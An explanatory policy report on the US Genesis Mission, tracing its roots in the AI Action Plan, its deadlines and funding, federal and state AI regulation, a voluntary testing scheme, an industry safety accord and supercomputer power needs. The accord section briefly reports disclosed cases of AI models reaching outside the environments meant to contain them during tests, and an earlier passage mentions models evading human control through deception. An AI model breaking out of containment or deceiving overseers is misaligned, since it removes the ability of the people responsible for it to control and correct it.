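# The Genesis Mission in the Trump administration's AI policy

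## What is the Genesis Mission, and how does it follow from the AI Action Plan?

The Genesis Mission (the Mission) is a US federal program that applies artificial intelligence (AI) to scientific research. President Donald Trump created it on 24 November 2025 by executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies. The Department of Energy (DOE), which runs 17 national laboratories, leads the program. The Mission's main task is to connect these laboratories, including their supercomputers and decades of experimental data, to AI models and automated laboratories in one shared system, the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform). Scientists in government, universities and companies would use the Platform to work on a list of national problems, such as fusion power, critical materials and the electric grid. By the Mission's first anniversary, the list had 33 entries,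 and 20 federal agencies were taking part, according to the DOE fact sheet *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

### From repeal to plan to order

The Trump administration's AI policy began ten months before the Genesis order. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on safe AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 rescinded Biden-era actions. Three days later Trump signed a short replacement, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order gave three White House advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving that goal, and had them review what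 agencies had done under Biden's order.

The result, "America's AI Action Plan" (the AI Action Plan), came out on 23 July 2025. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that executive orders on AI exports, data centers and ideological neutrality in language models accompanied it. The Genesis order followed four months later. Both the Plan and the Mission involve the assistant to the president for science and technology, Michael Kratsios, who also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The January order made the assistant one of three officials responsible for the Plan, and the Genesis order gives the assistant general leadership of the Mission.

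### What the Plan recommends for science

The White House organized *America's AI Action Plan* into three pillars. The first, on innovation, has 15 headings that range from cutting regulation to military use of AI. The second, on infrastructure, has eight, mostly about permits, the power grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third has seven, on diplomacy, export controls and security risks. Only two of the 30 headings, "Invest in AI-Enabled Science" and "Build World-Class Scientific Datasets", deal with using AI in science, and both are in the first pillar.

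AI systems can already model protein structures and new materials, but the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, reproduced by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy) argues in its passage on science that such predictions "are of little use if scientists cannot also increase the scale of experimentation". The administration therefore recommended investing in "automated cloud-enabled labs", where machines carry out experiments that scientists order remotely. Companies, agencies and research institutions would build these labs in collaboration with DOE's laboratories. The administration also recommended long-term agreements with focused research organizations, which are small bodies set up to solve one scientific problem. Finally, it recommended giving researchers credit in grant reviews for having released good datasets, and requiring federally funded researchers to disclose non-sensitive datasets that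 their AI models use.

The plan's stated aim for datasets is to build the world's largest and best collection of scientific data ready for AI training. The proposed steps are more modest, and include minimum quality standards for training data, easier access to federal statistical agencies' data, and possibly a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal land. The most concrete proposal is for two secure computing environments where researchers could run AI on restricted federal data, one at DOE and one at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research at universities.

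### What the order took from the Plan

Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), cites the Plan in its opening section, saying that it "recognizes the need to invest in AI-enabled science to accelerate scientific advancement". The order then turns three of the Plan's recommendations into duties of the Energy Secretary, who must assemble federal scientific datasets, provide secure computing and controlled access to the data, and deal with automated laboratories.

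The last of these is weaker in the order than in the Plan. The Plan urged agencies to invest in such laboratories. The order requires a review of existing ones and includes "experimental and production tools" among the Platform's parts, without specifying how many or where.

The order omits the Plan's recommendations on focused research organizations, the disclosure duty, credit for datasets in grant reviews and the genome program. It also does not name NSF, which the Plan names as a partner in much of its science agenda. The order adds a single lead department, a list of problems to work on, and AI models and agents built for science. (An AI agent is a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as planning and running a simulation.) McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, called the Platform a significant expansion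 of the Plan's dataset proposals, which seems right.

The Mission also had a precursor at DOE. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*, noted that it resembles Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, a 2024 DOE initiative under Biden that also aimed to coordinate the laboratories' supercomputers and integrate their datasets. The Action Plan gave the Mission its political justification and some of its content, but a good part of the design was probably already at DOE.

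### How the Mission works

Two officials lead the Mission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying it out within DOE and for building the Platform. Kratsios coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body for science policy across government, and issues guidance to keep the work in line with national objectives. The order allows Wright to appoint a senior political official to run daily operations, and he chose Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM.

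The Platform has six parts:

1. computing power, from the laboratories' supercomputers and from secure cloud services;
2. AI frameworks, including agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate routine work;
3. computational tools for prediction, simulation and design;
4. foundation models (large AI models that users can adapt to many tasks) for particular scientific fields;
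5. secure access to data, whether open, government-held, proprietary or computer-generated;
6. equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct.

These are meant to form a loop. A model trained on past data proposes experiments, a simulation rules out the hopeless ones, an automated laboratory runs the rest, and the results are added to the data. To build it, the Department of Energy has organized the laboratories' staff and resources into teams for data, infrastructure and models.

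The list of challenges determines what the loop is used for. Wright had to propose at least 20, covering advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Kratsios would then extend the list with proposals from other agencies, and Wright must revise it every year. Each entry in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* pairs a problem with a proposed use of AI. For example, one entry proposes automated design and faster permit review to address the high cost and slow permitting of buildings. In *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, Zhang (2026) reported Gil's view that a good candidate has "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model for it keeps improving as its size and training data grow. Gil said some scientific problems do not yet meet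 this standard because the data do not exist or the AI methods are not good enough.

The order sets out a framework for private partners but leaves most of the terms open. DOE may work with companies through cooperative research agreements, shared use of its facilities or other arrangements. It must write standard contracts, vet everyone who seeks access, and hold outsiders to strict rules on data, cybersecurity and exports. It must also settle who owns and may license inventions from the Mission, including those from AI-directed experiments. That last question matters a good deal to a company deciding whether to bring its best model.

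The Department of Energy (DOE) announced initial agreements with 24 companies in December 2025 and set up a consortium in February 2026 as a single point of entry. By November 2026 the consortium had about 70 members. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), a trade press report, describes firms as contributing now in the hope of revenue later. DOE has also said it will open parts of the Platform to qualified researchers and companies.

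Finally, Wright must report to the president every year on the Platform's condition, the integration of the laboratories, the users (including students), research results, partnerships, and any new powers the Mission needs.

### The deadlines

Most of these duties came with a date, counted from 24 November 2025.

| Due | Task | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send Kratsios at least 20 challenges | DOE published 26 on 12 February |
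| 30 days after that submission | Extend the list across agencies | New challenges from other agencies in July |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify available computing resources | Completion unconfirmed |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose first data and models; plan for adding more data | Completion unconfirmed |
| 22 July (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories | Review unconfirmed; four test sites announced in October |
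| 21 August (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working capability | Platform unveiled; demonstration on a challenge by this date unconfirmed |
| 24 November (one year) | First report to the president | Report unconfirmed; DOE issued a fact sheet |

The Department of Energy (DOE) completed the first task, possibly on time. DOE's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) appeared 20 days after the deadline, but the deadline was for sending Kratsios the list, not publishing it.

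The extended list appears to have been late however the deadline is interpreted. On 12 February, Kratsios was still looking forward to adding other agencies' challenges. The additions became public only in July, when *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) reported that more than 15 agencies were contributing. Unless the White House had a longer list that it didn't publish, it missed the deadline by at least four months.

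Less is known about the laboratory review, which the order does not require DOE to publish. In October DOE put $30 million over three years into four sites for testing robotics and "autonomous science", according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). Someone presumably checked what the laboratories already had before choosing the sites, but this is a guess.

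The 270-day deadline matters most because it concerns whether the Platform works. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reports that in February Gil promised an early version during 2026 but had not decided what form the demonstration would take. Brookhaven National Laboratory was then building a prototype on data from its particle accelerators, and its interim director expected the prototype to be ready within a few months. By 23 November the Platform had been unveiled, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026).

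So DOE has shown something, but it is unclear whether it had a working capability for one of the challenges by 21 August. Four weeks after that date, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the program's main web page, still described the Mission as "building" the Platform. The department's undated *The Genesis Mission Platform* says the system already "integrates" computers, laboratories and data, but gives no operating details. Gil told Wilkinson in November that a "huge amount of effort" remained to get existing datasets ready for AI. In any case, the order required Wright only to "seek to demonstrate" the capability.

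The first annual report goes to the president through Kratsios and the White House budget director, and the order does not require its public release. The anniversary fact sheet covers some of the same topics, such as projects, partners and a new supercomputer, but it is publicity and does not replace an account of what has and has not worked.

### The goal of doubling research productivity

The Mission's best-known target is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The target comes from *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), a press statement that the Department of Energy (DOE) released on the same day as the order. The order itself does not include the target. Its closest phrases are "dramatically accelerate scientific discovery" and "multiply the return on taxpayer investment". Within two days, Nuclear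 News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) noted that DOE had gone further than the president's text. DOE had the target from the start, although Wilkinson treats it as a goal that the Mission picked up over its first year.

Officials have not been consistent about what the mission is meant to double. The launch statement refers to "productivity and impact", Gil spoke there of "R&D productivity", and in February 2026 Kratsios spoke of doubling "the pace of discovery". A country can double its pace of discovery by hiring twice as many scientists, but to double productivity it has to get twice the results from the same money or the same people. Doing that over ten years requires growth of about 7.2 percent a year.

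Measuring that requires a unit of output, a unit of input and a starting year. Papers per research dollar would be the simplest ratio to compute but probably the worst, because language models make papers easy to write and the count could double with no gain in knowledge. Patents or new drugs per dollar are closer to what people care about, but they arrive years after the research.

A better approach might be to time fixed tasks with and without the Platform, such as getting from the idea for a material to a tested sample. Some of the challenges already have targets of this sort. In February the Department of Energy set out to make decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster and to cut development times for new materials from decades to months. An outsider could check each target, but the results would not add up to a national figure. Even if a national figure doubled by 2035, that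 would not by itself show that the Mission had caused it, because commercial AI tools are spreading through science with or without the Mission.

The Department of Energy (DOE) appears not to have published a measure for the doubling goal. The annual report must include "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", which are counts of output without a corresponding measure of input. The closest step so far is an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, which DOE announced in October 2026 and expressly tied to the goal.

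### The limits of the order

Congress has to fund the Mission, because an executive order cannot supply money. It does so through appropriations, the laws that set what agencies may spend in a fiscal year. The Genesis order uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times, to qualify the first demonstration, the other agencies' challenges, their use of the Platform, the integration of their data, the funding competitions and the fellowships. A general clause at the end extends the condition to everything else. Trump could therefore direct Wright to build the Platform, but Wright has to build it with whatever money Congress allows. Gil told Wilkinson that funding was limiting the Mission and that it could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted the project as its own.

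The order also creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. A university that DOE shuts out of the Platform cannot sue under the order, and neither can anyone who thinks DOE missed a deadline. Enforcement is up to the president, and a later president could revoke the order unilaterally, as Trump did with Biden's AI order.

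## What does the Mission show about the federal stance on AI regulation?

Biden's AI order told the Department of Energy (DOE) to test AI models for dangers and to use AI for science. The Genesis order greatly expands the scientific work, but it gives DOE no general role in testing models and puts no safety duty on the companies that build them. Congress has not passed a law that does either. Instead, there is a voluntary testing scheme, whose terms the White House was still withholding in September 2026, and a voluntary accord with six technology companies. Whether states may regulate AI developers is still disputed.

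### What Biden's order required

The toughest part of Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Secretary, within 90 days, to make companies disclose any "dual-use foundation model" they were training or planned to train (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined this as a large, general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

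Companies had to describe their training plans and security measures, and say who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over private industry for national defense.

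Until Commerce wrote a more precise definition, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. A company with an alarming test result had to disclose it and explain what it had done in response, but the rules did not require models to pass any test and gave the government no power to stop a release.

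The order separately gave DOE 270 days to plan tools for judging whether an AI model could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. It also required DOE to develop guardrails against those threats.

The order put DOE's science work under a different heading, on innovation. Within 180 days, DOE had to develop tools for building foundation models for basic and applied science, and expand partnerships that let companies and universities use its computers to build such models. It also had to set up an office to coordinate AI work across its 17 laboratories. A pilot program was to train 500 new researchers by 2025. The order tied much of this work to resilience against climate change and a clean energy economy.

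### What ended and what grew

Trump ended the reporting mandate when he revoked the order. In a background memo on Genesis, the House Republican Policy Committee says Trump's replacement order targets Biden-era provisions that "impose burdensome requirements" on developing and deploying AI.

What happened to DOE's testing tools is less clear. Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction to build them, but DOE kept its laboratories, its weapons experts and its own legal authority to do such work. The AI Action Plan later recommended that DOE help develop the science of evaluating AI models, alongside the Commerce Department's standards institute and NSF. Biden's order had required DOE to act by a deadline, but the plan's recommendation had none.

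The Genesis Mission expanded the science work of its 2024 precursor, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology. DOE had outlined four parts for that initiative: AI-ready data, computing, safe and trustworthy models, and applications. The Genesis order has close equivalents of the data, computing and applications parts, so DOE's scientists could carry on with much of what they were already planning. But the order has no separate part on safe models, and it replaces the earlier climate purpose with "energy dominance".

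### The rules in the Genesis order

The Genesis order's rules, some of them strict, mainly protect the government's own assets. Under the text in the Federal Register, Wright must run the Platform to federal standards for classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains, in addition to the vetting, data, export and intellectual property rules for outside partners. A company that never seeks access to the Platform has no duties under the order. One that joins must satisfy DOE that it will protect federal data, but it does not have to show that its models are safe.

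None of the six topics in the annual report to the president expressly covers accidents, misuse or unreliable models. The order's closest provision to a safety requirement is its review of robotic laboratories, which must cover the "technical and operational standards needed" for AI-directed experiments. Those standards could include biosafety, although the order does not mention it.

The change from Biden's order is easiest to see in biology. Biden's order set a much lower reporting threshold for biological models than for other models, while the Genesis order makes biotechnology a priority without any such reporting rule. Nothing suggests that the Mission's current biology projects are near the old threshold, and the old duty applied to companies, not to universities. But if a company trained a very large biological model with the Mission's help, the Genesis order would not require it to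 report dangerous capabilities.

### Whether the Mission pays for testing AI

The AI Action Plan also recommended research into how AI models work and how to control them. The Mission could pay for such research, but its recent awards show little sign of it. On 8 October 2026 DOE announced $159 million for 12 larger projects, in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). At least nine of them apply AI to a scientific or engineering problem:

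- simulating a fusion device;
- predicting RNA structures;
- particle physics calculations;
- managing geothermal reservoirs;
- extracting rare-earth elements;
- designing enzymes;
- designing chips for extreme conditions;
- running particle accelerators;
- correcting errors in quantum computers.

None of these nine is about testing AI models. The Mission's first-year portfolio has 297 projects, and some of the others may study how far scientists can trust a model's predictions. That work would also be useful for safety, but it differs from checking whether a commercial model can help someone build a weapon, which is what Biden asked DOE to do.

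### The fight over state laws

With no federal law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), states began writing their own. The administration has tried to stop them through preemption, which means using federal law to replace or block state law. A draft order against state AI laws leaked on 19 November 2025, the same week the Mission became public. Technology companies were preparing for that order when Trump signed the Genesis order instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. The signed text left out the leaked language, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025). The omission made the Mission easier to support. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backs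 state AI laws, responded to the order by calling AI "a game changer for scientific discovery", according to MacKenzie's *Trump Announces Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI*.

Republicans in Congress then tried to add a block on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, but gave up. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed a separate order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration turned to the courts. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of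 AI Models*.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard that would override state AI laws imposing "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's summary of its framework. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, their zoning powers over AI infrastructure, and control over their own use of AI. They could no longer regulate how companies develop AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

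A bipartisan version followed on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, frontier developers would have federal duties, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws they would displace. The draft would also give a permanent legal basis to CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois.

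Those three laws have similar requirements. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). It enacted its law in July 2026, seven months after Trump's order and a month after the House draft, despite the threat of court action by the task force.

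By September, Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a tougher Senate bill. It would impose a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would again override state AI laws. The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026) adds that the negotiators had not published a text and disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

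This would go well beyond Biden's reporting rules, which Trump had revoked, so it is odd that Republican leaders were discussing it. Preemption probably explains part of it. Companies want one set of national rules, and Democrats have little reason to give up the state laws unless those national rules are strong.

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counts dozens of AI bills introduced by members of Congress, but no federal standard had emerged by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the change but describes an opening for a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could still veto such a standard.

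### A voluntary testing scheme

The administration's position shifted in 2026 because of cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited set of organizations, and OpenAI announced a cyber model of its own. The law firm A&O Shearman credits the two models with "effectively reshaping the administration's approach to AI policy". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump withdrew a first version of an order on the subject over fears that it would hurt American competitiveness. He signed a revised version on 2 June.

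The order directed the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier models. Developers may then give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners" (Roll Call, 2026), but they may also refuse. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach, but noted that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release.

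The agencies finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy about the tests is defensible, since publishing a test of hacking ability would help hackers and companies that want to train to the test. There seems to be less reason to keep the names of participating companies from the public.

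Outside the Mission, the federal government now has a role in testing AI models. This role is narrower than the one Biden gave DOE because it centers on cyberattacks. DOE, which holds much of the government's expertise on nuclear weapons, is not among the three agencies in charge.

### "Super Intelligence" and the accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that makes "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's term for artificial intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his social media followers on two names, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes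 went to "super intelligence".

The new name does not change what the law covers, because SI means whatever federal law already defines as AI. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, so a fairly simple forecasting program can qualify. The name is likely to cause confusion, because AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than humans. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute.

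DOE quickly adopted the term "Super Intelligence". Its October announcement of Mission awards, nine days after the order, has the term in the headline and "SI" throughout the text, though "AI" remains in several project titles. Newsweek reported in December that use of the new term was uneven.

The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on the same day has more substance. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

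1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that models do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
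4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The concern about models breaking into systems came from cases that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed, in which their models reached outside the environments meant to contain them during tests. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

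The accord calls for an outside audit, which the reporting rules in Biden's order did not require. But the audit reports go to the company's own board, while Biden's order required companies to report test results to the government. The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

### One growth policy, or a gap in safety?

Defenders of the administration see light regulation and public investment as parts of the same policy. The House Republican memo presents Genesis as the next step after removing Biden's rules and publishing the AI Action Plan. Vice President JD Vance has said he would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

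The best argument for this view is that government and companies are good at different things. No company has much reason to clean up decades of public fusion data for its rivals to use, so the government should pay for that. Companies know far more than officials do about their own models, and a legal threshold such as 10^26 operations can go out of date within a few years. On this view, officials should spend on what the market neglects, avoid fixed rules, and step in when a specific danger appears. The June order fits this approach fairly well.

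Critics mostly object to the lack of safeguards around the Mission rather than to the Mission itself. Klobuchar insists that any Senate deal require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argues that the national security risks of the most advanced systems need a response that is "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate". It called the Obernolte-Trahan draft the best attempt so far, but opposed passing it as written because the draft would preempt too much state law and give federal agencies too little power.

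Opponents of mandatory safety testing argue that the government should fund scientific data because companies underinvest in what benefits everyone. The same reasoning applies to safety testing, and it is the strongest argument for making tests mandatory. A company bears the full loss from delaying a release but only part of the harm if its model helps someone attack a power grid. Voluntary testing is also least reliable when competition is fiercest, because companies then lose the most by delaying.

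The Mission is only modest evidence for the critics. A science program is not an obvious place for rules on commercial AI, and their absence from the Genesis order would matter little if they existed elsewhere. Still, a single Biden order gave DOE both jobs, while the Trump administration expanded the scientific one and left the other to voluntary arrangements. That choice is coherent, as its defenders say, but its safety depends on how companies respond to bad audit results, which none of the accord's four layers requires them to disclose to the public.

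## How does the Mission depend on the data-center and energy buildout?

The Genesis Mission so far uses very little power compared with the commercial data centers that the Trump administration wants built. Its one new supercomputer, Lux, probably draws less than 10 megawatts (MW), while a single commercial AI campus can draw more than 1,000. (One MW is roughly the average demand of 800 American homes.) Solstice, a planned machine, would draw much more than Lux, at 200 MW, but it has no public completion date. The Mission also uses computing time in commercial data centers, so it depends on the buildout for computing as well as power.

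### DOE's two jobs

The Department of Energy (DOE) runs the Mission and also carries out much of the policy on powering commercial AI. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), updated in May 2026, covers the Mission, plans for private data centers and power plants on DOE land, and Speed to Power, an initiative to get large power lines and power plants built faster.

Gil, the under secretary for science, oversees the Mission, while the under secretary of energy oversees the offices for electricity and nuclear energy, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). For fiscal year 2027, DOE requested $3.5 billion to "rapidly generate and transmit additional baseload power", including upgrades to coal, gas and nuclear generation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*. A funding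 breakdown from BCSE, a clean-energy business group, shows that this money and the $1.2 billion requested for DOE's new AI and quantum office would both come from unspent funds for hydrogen projects.

### Lux, Equinox and Solstice

DOE announced all three machines in late October 2025, four weeks before Trump created the Mission. They run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations.

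Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has more than 4,000 AMD GPUs in servers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The laboratory's original announcement, *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* (2025), also included Oracle's cloud service in the system. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing commentator, noticed that the references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026.

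Lux entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, on 16 November 2026, in 14th place with about 221 million billion calculations a second, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that Lux, the first Mission supercomputer, was live. The laboratory had aimed to deploy it in early 2026, and AMD later expected the Mission's funded projects to start on it in October, so the schedule seems to have slipped by roughly half a year.

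AMD and DOE are paying for Lux together. They put the total public and private investment in Lux and Discovery, a later Oak Ridge machine, at more than $1 billion. Zhang (2025), in *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*, found that the announcements did not include the companies' share and that the laboratories' spokespeople would not give it.

The return for AMD is clearer. The Mission gets half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one server running for one hour), and paying customers get the other half. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says AMD will use these paid hours for development and testing, and offer some to its own partners. The minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, a tenth of the hours on sale each year, which will deter most small firms. Lockwood understands that AMD pays for its time on roughly a cost-recovery basis. If so,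 AMD gets a large test system that a national laboratory houses and operates.

Equinox and Solstice are supercomputers planned for Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago. Equinox would have 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Solstice 100,000, and Oracle is a partner in both. *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) said that construction for Equinox would begin immediately, and NVIDIA (2025) expected the machine in the first half of 2026. Yet Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems*, an undated web page, describes both machines as "in the planning stages". Lux was the first Mission supercomputer to go live, so Equinox was probably not running by late November.

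The terms at Argonne are also vaguer than at Oak Ridge. DOE said the deal involved "shared investments and shared computing power" but did not publish how either would be split. Lockwood could not tell who was paying for Solstice. Some public money may go to running the machines. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the $1.2 billion request would cover operations and laboratory upgrades for all three, though the House spending bill left the office unfunded. If Solstice follows the Lux model, half of the largest AI machine in DOE's laboratories could do commercial work. Solstice would then be hard to classify as either a laboratory supercomputer or a commercial data center on laboratory land.

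In the meantime, the Mission can use computers that companies provide. The Argonne deal included immediate access to GPUs from Oracle. In July 2026, Microsoft pledged $60 million, of which $40 million is cloud computing and AI credits for researchers over three years. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, called the pledge "a mere drop in the bucket", which is fair compared with the cost of a supercomputer. But the pledge is still the Mission's most direct link to the commercial buildout. If cloud computing becomes scarcer or more expensive, the same credits will buy less research.

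### How much power the machines need

NVIDIA put Solstice's power at 200 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*. That is 2 kW per GPU, including the surrounding equipment. The same ratio gives about 20 MW for Equinox and 8 MW for Lux. The Lux estimate is rougher because Lux uses AMD chips rather than NVIDIA's.

| Facility | Power demand | Basis |
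|---|---|---|
| Lux | about 8 MW | Estimate from Solstice's ratio |
| Equinox | about 20 MW | Estimate from Solstice's ratio |
| Aurora, Argonne's current flagship | about 39 MW | Measurement for the Top500 |
| Solstice | 200 MW | NVIDIA's figure |
| OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas | 1,200 MW | Developer's plan of March 2025 |

Solstice would therefore need about five times as much power as Aurora, which was already a strain. ComEd, the Chicago area's electric utility, built a third substation on the Argonne campus to support Aurora. Nobody has published a plan for supplying Solstice with power.

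Lux, Equinox and Solstice together would account for about half of one percent of the power that US data centers could use by 2030. DOE's web page gives a projection that data centers will use up to 9 percent of US electricity by then, or an average of about 41,000 MW at the current national total of roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year.

### Permits, land and grid connections

Trump signed the main order on data-center construction, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, on 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out. It revoked an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. Biden had told the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three federal sites and lease them to AI developers, who would have had to match their electricity use with new clean power.

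Trump's order kept the offer of federal land and dropped the clean-power condition. It covers data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, along with the power lines, substations and generating equipment that serve them. It lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not wind or solar. Under the order, agencies are to shorten environmental reviews for qualifying projects, and the Commerce Department is to arrange financial support such as loans, grants and tax incentives.

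DOE cited this order when it announced the Argonne machines. By the estimates above, only Solstice is large enough to meet the 100 MW threshold, so the order probably doesn't help Lux or Equinox.

DOE had listed 16 possible sites for data centers on its own land in April 2025. In *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center* (July 2025), it chose four:

- Idaho National Laboratory, the main federal laboratory for nuclear energy;
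- the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the federal land around the laboratory that houses Lux;
- Paducah in Kentucky, where the government used to enrich uranium;
- the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons.

By the end of October 2025, as Zhang noted, DOE was soliciting proposals from developers. The program invites private companies to build data centers for their own customers. It is easy to confuse with the Mission because three of its four sites also have a national laboratory that belongs to the Mission. A data center at Oak Ridge would join the Mission only if DOE made a separate agreement to use it.

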